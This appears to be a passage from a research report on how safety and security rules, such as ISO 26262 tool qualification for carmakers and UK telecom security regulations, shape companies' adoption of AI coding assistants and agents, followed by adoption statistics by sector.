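ISO 26262 therefore does not ban the model, but a carmaker that cannot trust it must pay to detect its errors. *Tool Qualification for High Risk AI Applications*, an article by Validas, a German consultancy that sells qualification services, warns that a firm using a tool at TCL1 must verify everything the tool produces, which can cost more than qualifying the tool if people do the verifying by hand. A firm can choose the cheaper option for a compiler, but verification is at present the only realistic choice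 for a language model that drafts brake code.

When verification takes up most of the work, AI that speeds up only the writing of code saves a smaller share of the total time. In a hypothetical example, a brake function takes 4 hours to write and 12 hours to verify, and a model cuts the writing to 1 hour. The total falls from 16 hours to 13, a saving of 19%. If the model's unfamiliar code takes 2 more hours to verify, the saving shrinks to 6%. A firm that makes a booking app might spend 4 hours on writing and 2 on review, and the same model would halve its time. The rules explain only part of the difference between the two firms, since a careful carmaker would do most of those 12 hours of verification anyway.

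The clause may be only a small obstacle for a carmaker that already tests its safety-related code thoroughly. But a carmaker that wants agents to write such code and people only to review it cannot do so under the clause until somebody finds a way to qualify a language model. The higher levels of the maturity scale, where agents produce whole systems, depend on checking the output with less human work.

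Slotosch (2025), in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, proposes automating the checking as well. AI would design the architecture, write the code and the tests, and carry out reviews. Static analysis and measurements of test coverage would then check the results, leaving only a few human interventions. Slotosch, a co-founder of Validas, believes that such a toolchain could comply with ISO 26262, but calls the concept primarily theoretical. If similar models write the code and the tests, however, they may misunderstand a requirement in the same way. The tests would then pass even though the code is wrong, and measuring coverage would not reveal the error.

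### Checking generated code at a supplier

A trial at AUMOVIO, a large car-parts supplier, gives some idea of how well automatic checks work. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, built by staff at Amazon Web Services and AUMOVIO, that can write or edit a function, or verify code against rules inspired by automotive coding standards. Developers can start the verification themselves, on any code, because a model is poorly suited to judging whether code it wrote needs checking. Nine developers used the assistant for two weeks on their own production projects.

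Before the trial, the team scored generated code and AUMOVIO's existing production code on 822 functions. In C, code from the best model configuration broke an average of 1.22 coding rules per function, compared with 2.45 for the engineers' production code. On its face, this suggests that the model writes safer code than the engineers.

Zinovyeva and colleagues reject that reading. The model tends to add protective checks to every function, such as a test that a memory address is valid before the code uses it. Engineers often leave such a test out because they know another part of the program has already made it. The automatic checker only looks for patterns inside one function, so it counts the missing test as a violation. The redundant checks also use memory and make the timing of the code harder to analyse. In C++, where the rules dealt more with the company's own conventions, the engineers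 did better than any model, with 0.84 violations per function against 1.25 for the best model configuration.

Such scores measure how closely the code resembles a list of approved patterns, so they would not prove that a carmaker would catch a model's errors. The team also did not check whether the generated functions compiled, passed tests or met their requirements, which a carmaker would need to show to argue for TCL1. For production use, the team recommends established automotive analysers.

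The developers seem to have understood this. Of the nine, one said the output always followed the rules and five said it did most of the time. Four used the assistant daily and four rarely. Verification was the most-used function, with four of ten selections against three each for writing and editing, but that margin is too small to mean much. The more interesting result is that developers also verified code they had written themselves, so the coding standards gave them a reason to use the assistant besides generating code.

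Two other papers describe ways to strengthen the checks, though both approaches still require a reviewer. *Generating Automotive Code* (2025) combines model-written code with static analysis and test-driven development, in which the tests are written before the code. *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes automatic sanity checks on generated driver-assistance code to reduce reviewers' effort.

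### Risk assessment and the two-reviewer rule

One automotive company in the twelve-company study could not use its risk-assessment system for safety-related work. An engineer gives the system a description of a vehicle function and a list of ways it could malfunction. The system works out the possible combinations of circumstances, passes each to specialised agents that assess how severe the harm would be, and produces a table of requirements. A person evaluates only the final result, because the company did not want human opinions to bias the earlier steps.

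Under ISO 26262, using AI for risk assessment may be less safe than using it to write brake code, even though risk assessment looks like paperwork. Engineers use the assessment to assign each function an ASIL, which determines how strictly they test it. If an agent underrates the severity of a malfunction, engineers will test the function less strictly, and the tests cannot expose the mistake because they come from the same requirements. Only the final reviewer could catch it, and a reviewer who sees a finished table may be inclined to accept it.

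An engineer at the company told Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues that in safety-related fields "you need to know what are the bugs or the weaknesses" of a tool. Under the rule, a firm may use a checker that always misses one kind of error if the firm knows about the gap and covers it another way. A language model is difficult to qualify because its mistakes are hard to list in advance, even if it makes fewer than the checker.

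Another company required two evaluators to review all code. A second reviewer can catch errors the first misses, but if AI doubles the amount of code, it also doubles the reading for both. A participant there said the aim was for AI to reduce the reviewers' mental load without weakening the quality control that regulation requires. The two-reviewer rule might therefore encourage the company to adopt AI that prepares reviews and discourage it from adopting AI that only produces more code.

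The same company's safety process was part of the reason its tools were hard to connect to AI agents. It used Gerrit, a code-review system that suited its safety work, instead of the more common GitHub, which works better with agents.

Safety rules do not explain every gap in how carmakers use AI. In *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development*, Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025) asked nine partners in a German research project, seven of them from industry, about their use of generative AI. All nine used it, mostly for code, but only one used it for handling requirements. They suggest that firms do not want to send their requirements to a commercial AI service because the requirements are valuable and often covered by non-disclosure agreements. The survey cannot show how common any of this is, because it had only nine respondents and all were already in an AI-related project.

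### Model updates and long product lives

Many firms use language models that run on a vendor's computers, and the vendor can replace the model without telling them. Suppose this happens to the model that drafts the brake function. Under full independent testing, most of the carmaker's evidence remains valid, because the tests are based on the requirements and every new draft has to pass them. The carmaker should still consider whether the new model makes mistakes that the tests rarely catch. Under human review alone, the carmaker would have had to qualify the original model, and its evidence would now describe a version it no longer uses. It might not know that it had to qualify the new one.

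Aviation has more detailed rules for changes to tools. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) summarises DO-330, the standard for qualifying tools that engineers use to develop aircraft software. A firm can keep using an unchanged tool in an unchanged setting without requalifying it. If the tool changes, the firm does an impact analysis to find which parts of the old evidence still hold, and renews the rest. Users of a language model can rarely do this analysis, because the vendor does not list what changed inside the model and a small retraining can affect any of its answers.

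Firms could at least track which evidence depends on the model. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) proposes recording what each item depends on, so that a new model would invalidate the AI-assisted reviews but not a verified record of how the software was built.

One company in the twelve-company study has its own programming languages and hardware. Its teams in different parts of the world worked on the same code but sometimes received different versions of a model, which gave conflicting output. The company wanted vendors to guarantee by contract that old versions would stay available, with a handover if the vendor went bankrupt. It could also run models on its own machines, where they would not change without notice, but those models were less capable. Inconsistent versions are therefore a barrier to adoption, but a firm with enough money can overcome it with either remedy.

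In a January 2026 paper, Sun and Staron reported similar concerns among ten experts at four companies. The companies work in communications, electronics, energy control and machinery. None is a carmaker, but some participants referred to automotive requirements. The companies expect determinism, meaning that the same source code and tools always produce the same program. They also need traceability for as long as a product is in use, which can be more than ten years. "We can check in the compiler from ten years ago, but not the LLM", said one participant, meaning that the firm can archive the old compiler and run it again, but cannot do this with a large language model on somebody else's servers.

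Determinism may not matter for code that a model has only drafted, because the firm archives the code and can rebuild the same program from it at any time. The firm cannot exactly repeat the process by which an engineer wrote a function, either. Its records need to provide traceability, which they can do whether an engineer or a model wrote the code. Determinism matters much more if the model becomes part of the process that turns requirements into software, so that engineers regenerate the code with each change, or if the firm relies on the model's assessment as evidence. Both uses would go beyond using AI as an assistant.

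The companies' remedies fit this distinction. Some store their prompts in version control beside the code, and one participant's team saved every prompt it had used for production code. Others let the model compile its own code and correct the errors, which one expert said made it much better. Sun and Staron suggest that firms may come to define reproducibility as getting software that behaves the same within fixed limits, rather than an identical program. They think safety certification in other regulated fields already works somewhat like this. If assessors accepted that definition, part of the ceiling would become a barrier, without any change to the models.

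### AI inside the vehicle

A neural network that recognises pedestrians is part of the product, so a different set of standards applies. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a sensor that fails or a program that crashes. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are still unsafe, such as a camera system that has never learned to recognise a person pushing a bicycle across a motorway. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 according to the engineering-software vendor Ansys, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with less agreement behind it. The research institute Fraunhofer IKS treats the three documents as one safety lifecycle for AI in cars.

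Much of ISO/PAS 8800 is about data. Validas lists data properties that the specification covers, including accuracy, completeness and representativeness, and treats the loss of each as a possible failure of the tools that prepare the data. For example, if a labelling tool drops all the pictures taken at night, the data are no longer representative. The carmaker then decides whether a later step would detect the error.

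Validas applies the same logic to neural-network tools as to brake code. Training software often needs only TCL1, even though it shapes the network directly, because separate tests of the trained network should reveal errors. The software that calculates the test results usually needs TCL3, because a bad network could pass if the software miscalculates the share of pedestrians that the network recognised. A tool that calculates a percentage is easy to qualify, however, with test cases such as an empty set of pictures. A carmaker can therefore use simple, well-understood tools to justify putting a network that nobody fully understands into a car, provided its test pictures represent the road well enough.

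Carmakers also limit what the AI can do. *How AI impacts the qualification of safety critical automotive software*, an article in eeNews Europe, notes that few, if any, safety-critical systems consist entirely of AI. Usually an AI component sits inside a conventional system, and engineers show that a failure in one part cannot spread to another. For instance, a neural network may output a braking command, which a small conventional program then checks for plausibility. This lets carmakers use AI in functions for which they could not qualify it alone, but it also prevents the AI from making the final decision.

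In the European Union, safety law applies to AI in cars through type approval, which requires a national authority to approve each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. American makers certify their own cars. The European authority assesses how the vehicle performs and how the maker controls its processes, not whether a person or a model wrote the code. Many of the technical requirements are in United Nations regulations, such as No. 152 on emergency braking and No. 157 on automated lane keeping. If a carmaker retrains a network in cars it has already sold, it has to work out whether the change affects anything the authority approved. This gives carmakers a reason to update such networks in occasional, well-tested steps rather than let them keep learning on the road.

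Type approval has put a hard limit on sales of driverless cars. The EU's first rules for approving fully automated driving systems, from 2022, covered only small series, which for passenger cars meant at most 1,500 vehicles of a type a year. A carmaker could not exceed that number by spending more, though it could develop the technology as far as it liked.

The EU's AI Act adds little directly to the rules for cars, although Validas lists it first among the rules for high-risk AI. The Act sets duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight, but these do not apply directly to motor vehicles, which are in a separate part of its product list (Section B of Annex I). Instead, the European Commission must take these duties into account when it writes new technical rules for AI safety components under the type-approval law. A carmaker's AI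 braking function will therefore have to meet them through type approval, if and when the Commission writes them in, regardless of the Act's own timetable.

The Act does apply directly to some other AI in the same company. A system that ranks job applicants is high-risk under another annex, so a carmaker's personnel department may have more duties under the Act than its brake engineers do. Neither annex lists ordinary code assistants.

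Firms do not always know this. One of Sun and Staron's participants, from an electronics company, said they were waiting for clear guidance on what the Act would mean for validating software. Uncertainty about a rule can delay adoption even if the rule turns out not to apply, and the firm would see regulation as the cause of the delay.

### Functions that the law requires

Some safety rules require carmakers to fit automated functions. The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 introduced these requirements in stages, first for newly approved vehicle types and two years later for every new car.

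| Function | New types from | All new cars from |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking for vehicles and obstacles | July 2022 | July 2024 |
| Warning when the driver is drowsy | July 2022 | July 2024 |
| Emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists | July 2024 | July 2026 |
| Warning when the driver is distracted | July 2024 | July 2026 |

A 2024 rule from the US road-safety regulator gave most carmakers until September 2029 to fit emergency braking that also detects pedestrians.

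These rules set out what a car must do, and the maker chooses the technology. None of them requires AI by name. A car can detect drowsiness from the driver's steering without machine learning, and radar with conventional software can detect a stationary lorry. Recognising a cyclist or following the driver's gaze is much harder without a trained model, and carmakers generally use cameras and neural networks for these tasks. The rules therefore push carmakers towards AI more strongly in the functions that became compulsory for all new European cars in July 2026 than in those required since 2024.

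The effect of the rules depends on what carmakers would have done without them. A maker of expensive cars probably had emergency braking years earlier, because buyers wanted it and it improved crash-test ratings. The maker of a cheap small car may have left it out to save money, and for that firm the law did determine whether the car contained AI. As in the earlier example, the rule decides the outcome only for firms near the break-even point, but here it leads them to adopt AI.

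The rules also create work that suits AI. Petrovic and colleagues describe research systems that read regulations and accident reports and turn them into test scenarios for automated driving. Some values in Regulations 152 and 157 appear only in diagrams, so engineers also need models that can interpret images. A carmaker with several dozen markets and thousands of pages of regulations has more reason to buy such a system than a firm that faces no regulations. An error in a generated scenario also does less harm than one in brake code, as long as engineers check that the set of scenarios is complete.

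However, safety rules mainly encourage the use of AI in the car itself, and they need not make a carmaker's own engineers more advanced in their use of AI. A carmaker can meet the requirement for distraction warnings by buying a finished camera unit from a supplier. The supplier's engineers train the network, prepare the data and qualify the tools, while the carmaker's engineers connect the unit and test it in the car.

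## How security rules affect AI use in telecommunications

Security rules affect AI use in telecommunications mainly by limiting where information useful to an attacker may go and who or what may change the network. For example, a language model needs to see a faulty router's configuration file to help an engineer fix it, but that file could also help an attacker. Carmakers face a different problem when they use a model to draft brake code, which they can do if their tests reliably expose its errors.

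### What British operators have to do

The United Kingdom has unusually detailed rules. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gives operators a general duty to identify and reduce the risk of security compromises, and the regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to 10% of turnover. *The Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022* (2022) turn this general duty into specific ones, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026) gives technical guidance on meeting them. The department revised the code in July 2026. Operators had found the old version ambiguous in places, according to the government's consultation response, *Proposals to update the Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2022 government response*.

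The code is meant for operators with a relevant turnover of at least £50m a year. Smaller operators must meet the duties but do not have to follow the code, and the regulations exempt the very smallest. Part of the compliance cost is therefore lower for smaller operators, whereas every firm in the earlier worked example paid the same fixed sum.

Most of the duties require measures that are "appropriate and proportionate", and an operator may depart from the code if it can justify its approach to Ofcom. The regulations do not mention language models. The table shows how their general duties and the code's guidance apply to four things an engineer might want to do.

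| The engineer wants to | Main obstacle | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Have a cloud model write code for a customer app, using made-up data | Hardly any | None needed |
| Paste a live router configuration into a cloud model | Operators should avoid sharing data from the live network | Remove the identifying details and use an approved vendor that deletes the data |
| Connect a cloud-hosted agent to the network to read fault data | Even read-only access counts as a risk | Copy the data to a separate system first |
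| Let the agent change the network | People must propose and approve significant changes | The agent drafts the change and two people sign it off |

The second row depends on what the file contains. The regulations define sensitive data as the content of communications, or data that controls or contributes significantly to a "security critical function", meaning one likely to affect the working of the whole network or a material part of it. The configuration of a central router would almost certainly count as sensitive data, but the code for a billing page probably would not.

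If an operator has to send network data to a supplier, the code recommends that it sanitise the data, authorise the transfer, ensure that the supplier deletes everything afterwards, and confirm the protection by audit and testing. An engineer can sanitise the data in minutes by replacing addresses and passwords with placeholders, although this may hide the fault if two routers have been given the same address. Nobody can do the other steps for a personal chatbot account. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes in its *Regulatory Outlook* that the revised code extends data protection beyond personal data to network data, so a file without customer names still needs care.

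The vendor of a model that helps to configure a network would probably count as a third-party supplier too. The operator's contract would then have to require the vendor to disclose and reduce security risks, let the operator monitor its activities relating to the network, and cooperate after an incident. The operator would also need a written plan for keeping the network running if the supply stops. A national operator can negotiate such terms with an AI company, but a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard contract or go without the model.

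### Access, location and logs

Network engineers have often configured equipment from the same computer they use for email. The code requires operators to separate computers that can access the internet from those that can manage the network. Engineers therefore cannot use an online chatbot on the computer they use to configure a router, and must move each question and answer across a controlled boundary. A model running on the protected side would remove this inconvenience.

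An agent that acts on the network needs its own credential, like any other system with access to critical functions. For significant or manual changes, one authorised person must propose the change and a second person with security responsibilities must approve it. An agent can prepare the change but cannot replace either person. Smaller automated changes do not need this two-person process, and operators must make changes through automated functions where possible. The rules therefore leave agents a good deal to do, but do not let them redesign the network on their own.

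The location rules depend on what the AI does. Tools that monitor the network in real time, or analyse the content of communications, must not be stored in or accessible from China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. An operator may keep them in other countries if it identifies and reduces the risks. Operators must also be able to run the network without people, equipment or data abroad if necessary. Under the code, this means maintaining basic voice, text and data connections for a month after losing international links. An operator could use a model hosted in Ireland to diagnose faults, as long as its engineers can still diagnose them without it.

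Operators normally need board-level approval before holding data abroad on more than 100,000 British subscribers, or on the operation of large parts of the network. Sending one sanitised file to a foreign data centre falls well below that threshold, but giving a model hosted there continuous access to the network's fault records may not.

The 2026 revision made the rules for network agents clearer and stricter. According to the government's change log, *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026), automation is now likely to count both as a security critical function and as a "network oversight function", meaning a component that controls security critical functions. Operators should normally keep oversight equipment in the UK, with UK-based staff, as far as is reasonably practicable, and must monitor it more closely.

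The department recommends automation for reducing human error and speeding up security fixes. It wants operators to consider whether their data come from a trusted source, whether the outputs are as expected, and how easily they could undo a change or return to manual control. By the end of 2028, operators should be validating the data and software in their automation pipelines and checking the outputs.

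The logging duty is easier to meet than it may seem. Operators must record all access to critical functions and keep the records for at least 13 months, long enough to capture changes that happen once a year. The code recommends recording who logged in, what they did, when, from where and why, with a link to the work ticket. When a person applies a configuration that a model drafted, the log shows that person, but when an agent applies it, the log has to show the agent's actions.

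The operator does not have to prove in either case that the model would give the same answer again. Variability makes a language model hard to qualify as a tool for brake software, but it matters much less here because the record describes what happened to the network, not how the model reached its suggestion.

### Europe and the United States

The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, covers telecom operators along with energy, transport and other essential sectors. It requires them to manage supplier risks, control access, handle incidents and send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant one. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be liable for failures. Member states write the directive into national law, so the details vary, but NIS2 itself contains no two-person rule and does not require operators to keep data in the EU. Whether an engineer may use a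 cloud model depends mostly on the operator's own risk assessment, so two operators under the same law could reasonably reach different answers.

American federal rules focus on who the supplier is. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) lists equipment and services it considers a threat to national security, from companies such as Huawei and ZTE, and generally refuses to authorise new equipment on the list. After hackers whom American officials linked to China broke into several networks, the FCC ruled in January 2025 that carriers had a general legal duty to secure their networks, but it withdrew the ruling that November. An engineer who wants to use an American model vendor therefore faces few federal obstacles like those in Britain, although a carrier's own policies and government contracts may be as strict as the British rules.

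### A telecom company that splits its work

The twelve-company study includes a telecoms company, the one whose teams received conflicting answers from different model versions. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues rated it at Level 2. The company divides its AI work between cloud and local models according to how sensitive the data are. The local models run in sandboxes, isolated environments with no outside connection, which keeps confidential code inside the company.

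AI agents already routinely review code at the company. The interviewees estimated that this had cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours. Other factors may have contributed to the reduction, but it is a large gain for a company under security constraints.

The company still could not connect its agents into one end-to-end pipeline, because it faced all four barriers identified in the study. To work around the limit on how much a model can read, it split large inputs into pieces and stored them in a searchable database, but updating the database as the code changed was expensive. It sometimes trained models from scratch for its own programming languages. Of the four barriers, only data confidentiality is clearly a matter of security.

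Even the company's caution about the cloud may not come from the law, since the study attributes it to practitioners' distrust of cloud providers. The company may also make network equipment rather than run a network, because its proprietary languages and hardware are more typical of equipment makers. In that case, duties like the British ones would apply to it mainly through its customers' contracts.

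The company wanted vendors to keep old model versions available because it had to be able to reproduce earlier states of its software. The British regulations require operators to plan for the end of a supply contract, so an operator could ask for the same clause on security grounds.

### What local models cost

Local models are generally weaker than the best cloud models, because a company can host only models it has trained or open-weight models, which their developers let others download. The strongest open-weight models have usually trailed the strongest closed ones by some months. Many of them come from Chinese developers, so an operator that avoids Chinese models on security grounds is left with even weaker options.

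How much this matters depends on how long checking takes. In a hypothetical example, an engineer needs 4 hours to do a task by hand. A cloud model gets 80 out of 100 tasks right and a local model gets 60. The engineer checks every answer and redoes the wrong ones.

| | Hours saved per 100 tasks, with half an hour of checking each | Hours saved per 100 tasks, with two hours of checking each |
|---|---|---|
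| Cloud model | 270 | 120 |
| Local model | 190 | 40 |

The local model wastes 80 more hours whether checks are quick or slow, because the engineer has to redo 20 more tasks. Those hours are 30% of the time AI would otherwise save when checks are quick, and two-thirds when they are slow. With slow checks, a local model that got only half the tasks right would save nothing. The most sensitive network work often takes the longest to check, so security restrictions may remove the largest share of AI's benefit where AI already saves the least time.

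Splitting the work limits the loss. If 30 of the 100 tasks were sensitive and checks were quick, the company would lose 24 hours of savings instead of 80. It would also have to pay for the hardware and for people to run it, a cost that a large company can spread over many engineers.

The loss from being confined to local models is also partly a delay. If open-weight models reach a given standard some months after closed ones, a confined company will eventually have models that good, unless its work keeps requiring better ones. In the meantime the gap is a barrier, which the company can reduce by buying better hardware, adapting models to its own code, or negotiating for a cloud vendor to host a closed model in a suitable country.

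### Staff who do not wait for approval

For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 managers and specialists at 27 Australian operators of critical infrastructure, seven of them in communications, between December 2025 and April 2026. Australian law requires these operators to manage security risks and report cyber incidents, and most had introduced AI cautiously. But only one reported no unsanctioned AI use by staff, and it had blocked unapproved tools early. One interviewee estimated use elsewhere at "close to 80 or 90% of people".

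Slow procedures were one of the causes of unsanctioned AI use. One interviewee complained that five-year planning cycles left no room to adopt new technology. Another said an organisation could miss its chance if it failed to foresee an investment before a four-year regulatory cycle began. These complaints are mostly about budgets, and security rules seem to have caused only part of the delay. Approved tools cost money, while staff already had chatbots on their phones. Providing an official tool reduced unsanctioned use but did not end it.

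Staff mostly used the chatbots to draft documents, look things up and get help with code, but some of this use was risky. Employees had uploaded engineering drawings and regulatory submissions, and one organisation's monitoring software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Several managers thought a leak mattered little if it contained no customer data, a view the revised British code tries to correct. Administrators with special access rights, whose accounts attackers would most like to have, had also installed AI tools without approval.

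However, no one reported unsanctioned agents, and some said that their most sensitive systems were well locked down. The controls apparently failed to stop staff from using AI but did limit how deeply it entered the organisation's systems. On the six-level scale, these organisations had plenty of Level 0 use that management had not chosen and could not fully see. Some could have reported in a survey that they had not adopted AI even though most of their staff were using it.

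All the organisations blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese AI service, after the government advised against it. Staff had plenty of substitutes, and a warning about one named product is easier to follow than a general duty to protect data. The general duty is harder to apply when employees are working to a deadline and can use AI on their phones.

The study has no comparison group of unregulated organisations, so it cannot show whether strict rules increase hidden AI use. Managers may also overestimate or underestimate how much their staff use AI. The study does show that a regulated firm's official adoption of AI can differ greatly from its staff's actual use.

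### AI that helps to run the network

Operators also use AI in the network itself, for example to predict traffic, find faults or switch off radio equipment at night to save electricity. The EU's AI Act can apply directly to such systems, whereas it applies to cars through type approval. The Act classes AI as high-risk when the AI is a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which includes public telecom networks.

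The EU AI Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure narrowly, as systems that directly protect its physical integrity or people's health and safety, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. A system that controls fire alarms in a data centre is an example. The preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, such as a model that detects network intruders. A model that routes traffic more efficiently is probably also outside the category. A system that protects capacity for emergency calls when the network is overloaded is harder to classify, because a mistake could lead to deaths.

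An operator whose system counts as high-risk under the AI Act must make sure trained people can oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. Logs that also fall under the British 13-month rule would already meet that minimum. For most network AI, though, the telecom security rules are likely to matter more than the AI Act.

### Rules that favour AI

Several security duties give operators a reason to use more AI. The British regulations require automated monitoring of critical functions where possible. Under the code, operators must analyse logs within five minutes, build models of normal traffic, and use automated tools to pick out events that need a person's attention. People cannot read a national network's logs that fast. Fixed rules can catch some problems, such as a login from a forbidden country, but machine learning is commonly used to learn what is normal and flag departures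 from it.

Whether a duty to block fraud leads operators to use AI also depends on how difficult the required task is, as with emergency braking in cars. Since December 2024, Singapore has required mobile operators to filter text messages for known malicious links, and operators that fail to do so may have to compensate victims. They could meet this duty with a simple list of bad links. A list would not catch scams that use a new link or none, so an operator required to catch those would need software that can judge the message itself.

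Some evidence suggests that regulated organisations are better prepared for this kind of AI. Nott (2025), in *Organizational Adaptation to Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, reviewed 25 studies and found higher readiness in finance and critical infrastructure, which had mature security, dedicated AI teams and structured governance. The review relies on published documents, in which organisations tend to present themselves well, and it cannot separate the effect of regulation from that of money. Its findings are still consistent with the idea that firms that already log everything and control every account have done part of the work of introducing agents.

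### How the effect differs from that of safety rules

The main difference from carmaking is that a telecom company can pay for a way to use AI within the rules. A carmaker that wants agents to write safety-related code without thorough independent testing would have to qualify a language model, and no amount of money can currently produce the evidence for that. A telecom company that cannot send code to the cloud can host a model itself, though it will need more hardware and get weaker results. Security rules on data therefore mostly hinder AI use, but probably don't prevent it at large firms. A small operator is more likely to go without AI, because it has fewer engineers to spread the cost over and less power over its vendors.

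Security rules also take effect earlier than safety rules. The safety standard allows a car engineer to ask a cloud model to draft a brake function and rely on later tests, whereas a telecom engineer may be unable to include real data in a prompt. Safety rules thus mainly hinder the higher levels of the maturity scale, while security rules can hinder even everyday use of an ordinary assistant, which staff find easiest to move to their own phones.

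A telecom operator must have two people approve each significant network change, however much it spends, just as a carmaker must complete its tests. The telecom rule is easier to satisfy because it requires two signatures, not proof that the AI agent is reliable. How much the rule limits automation depends on how many changes count as significant, which the regulations leave undefined. An operator that defines the term narrowly can automate much more than one that counts nearly every change, because its agents will wait for signatures less often.

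## Whether regulated industries use AI less

Finance ranks near the top of official statistics on AI use, although it answers to more supervisors than almost any other industry. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that safety and security rules keep firms from using AI. If that were true, the most heavily regulated industries should rank near the bottom. But the statistics can't show how many firms in an industry would use AI without those rules.

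### The American count

The U.S. Census Bureau runs the largest regular survey, with a sample of about 1.2 million employers split into six groups. It sends the questions to one group every two weeks, so each firm gets them every twelve weeks. These are the answers it had collected by 3 May 2026, under the broader question it had asked since November 2025.

| Sector | Used AI in the past two weeks | Expected to use it within six months |
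|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% | about 42% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | about 39% |
| All firms | 19.8% | about 23% |
| Retail | about 14% | about 17% |

The information sector includes software companies and publishers as well as telecom operators, so its figure is a poor measure of AI use in telecoms. Manufacturing is just as broad and includes carmakers, bakeries and furniture workshops.

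Reported AI use has risen since May. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the Census results by Kent Applied, a consultancy that sells AI services to health care organisations, shows 24.6% of all firms using AI in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, by the software developer Willison (2026), describes how an executive order then led the bureau to change its wording again and ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The overall rate barely moved, to 24.2% and then 25.0%, so the new term does not seem to have confused many people.

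AI use in health care, another regulated sector, has stayed above the average, at 27.6% in the last survey before the rewording. Its lead over the average shrank from 2.9 points in the winter to 1.8 points by early autumn, measured in twelve-week averages. Differences within the sector are larger than that lead, with nursing and residential care facilities using AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care. Both groups handle patients' records under the same federal privacy law, so that law cannot be the main reason for the difference.

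The wording of the question matters most in manufacturing. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the last results under the old question about production with the first results under the broader question. The share of manufacturers reporting AI use rose by 7.5 points, or 159%, which implies a move from about 5% to about 12%. The share in professional services rose by only 47%. Some of the increase was real growth in the weeks between the two sets of results, but most manufacturers that use AI seem to use it outside production. Product safety standards would produce this pattern, since they don't apply to the sales office. Convenience would too, because a chatbot can draft a quotation the day a firm buys it but can't run a press. Many manufacturers also face few or no safety standards.

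Other American surveys give far higher numbers, mainly because they count different things. Allen compares the Census figure, 18% of firms at the end of 2025, with a survey of senior executives in which firms that use AI employed 78% of the workforce. Only 0.9% of American firms have 250 or more employees, but they employ 56% of workers. A Census percentage therefore mostly reflects small businesses, while safety and security rules affect large ones most.

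### The European count

About 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used at least one AI technology in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, cited in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Use was highest in information and communication, at more than 60%, followed by professional and scientific services, at about 40%, according to the EU's open-data portal, data.europa.eu.

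The survey behind Eurostat's ranking leaves out the whole financial section of the EU's industry classification, as the method note reproduced in EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* explains. The ranking therefore omits banks and insurers, which limits what it can show about whether regulated firms keep up or fall behind in using AI.

The information and communication figure can't stand in for telecoms either. If one firm in twenty in that group were a telecom company, raising telecom companies' AI use from 10% to 90% would raise the group's average by only four points. A proper European comparison would best start with Eurostat's finer table of 50 activity groups, which DBnomics' *Artificial intelligence by NACE Rev. 2 activity* (2025) reproduces. But even a narrow row for vehicle-making would consist largely of small parts suppliers, and some of these, such as firms that stitch seat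 covers, have little to do with tool qualification for brake software.

National statistics offices have newer figures. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that 37% of firms in Germany use AI, up from 26% in 2025. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that 55% of firms in Finland do, up 17 points in a year. The Finnish share is 83% among firms with at least 100 employees and 96% in publishing and ICT services.

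In 2025 about 38% of Finnish firms used AI, compared with about 9% of Cypriot firms, although both countries were under the same EU data-protection law and the same AI Act. EU rules therefore cannot be the only thing that determines whether a firm adopts AI. But the two economies differ in many other ways, and national authorities do not all enforce EU law in the same way, so the fourfold gap does not show that the rules have little effect.

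### Why finance is near the top

Firm size can explain only part of finance's lead in AI use. In Willison's averages of the six surveys up to early October, 40.7% of American firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of firms with five to nine employees, the lowest rate of any size class. If every finance firm had at least 250 employees and every retailer had five to nine, size alone would produce a gap of about 20 points, roughly the gap between finance and retail in May. But most finance firms are small, because the sector includes local insurance agencies and independent advisers.

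The kind of work a firm does probably affects its AI use more than regulation does. Bonney and colleagues found that among firms whose workers use generative AI, 85% report using it for writing or editing, 50% for searching for information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. These tasks make up much of the work in an insurance office. Firms use AI least in distribution, production and sourcing, which make up much of the work in a shop or factory. A firm that mainly handles text has more uses for a language model, however it is regulated.

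In research on European firms, Garbers and Gregory (2026), in *The Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence Across Firms*, found that AI use was concentrated in larger, younger, knowledge-intensive firms in urban regions, and that workforce skills were a key driver. Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, in *Who Adopts AI?*, found that Danish firms were more likely to adopt AI if they were larger and had better digital infrastructure and a more educated workforce. Financial firms tend to have most of these characteristics.

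The best available comparison holds firm size roughly constant. Among very large American firms, Bonney and colleagues found that 50% to 60% used AI in finance, in information and in professional services. Big banks have to justify many of their models to supervisors, while big consultancies mostly do not. If financial rules had a large effect on whether big firms use AI at all, the rate in finance should differ noticeably from the rate in professional services.

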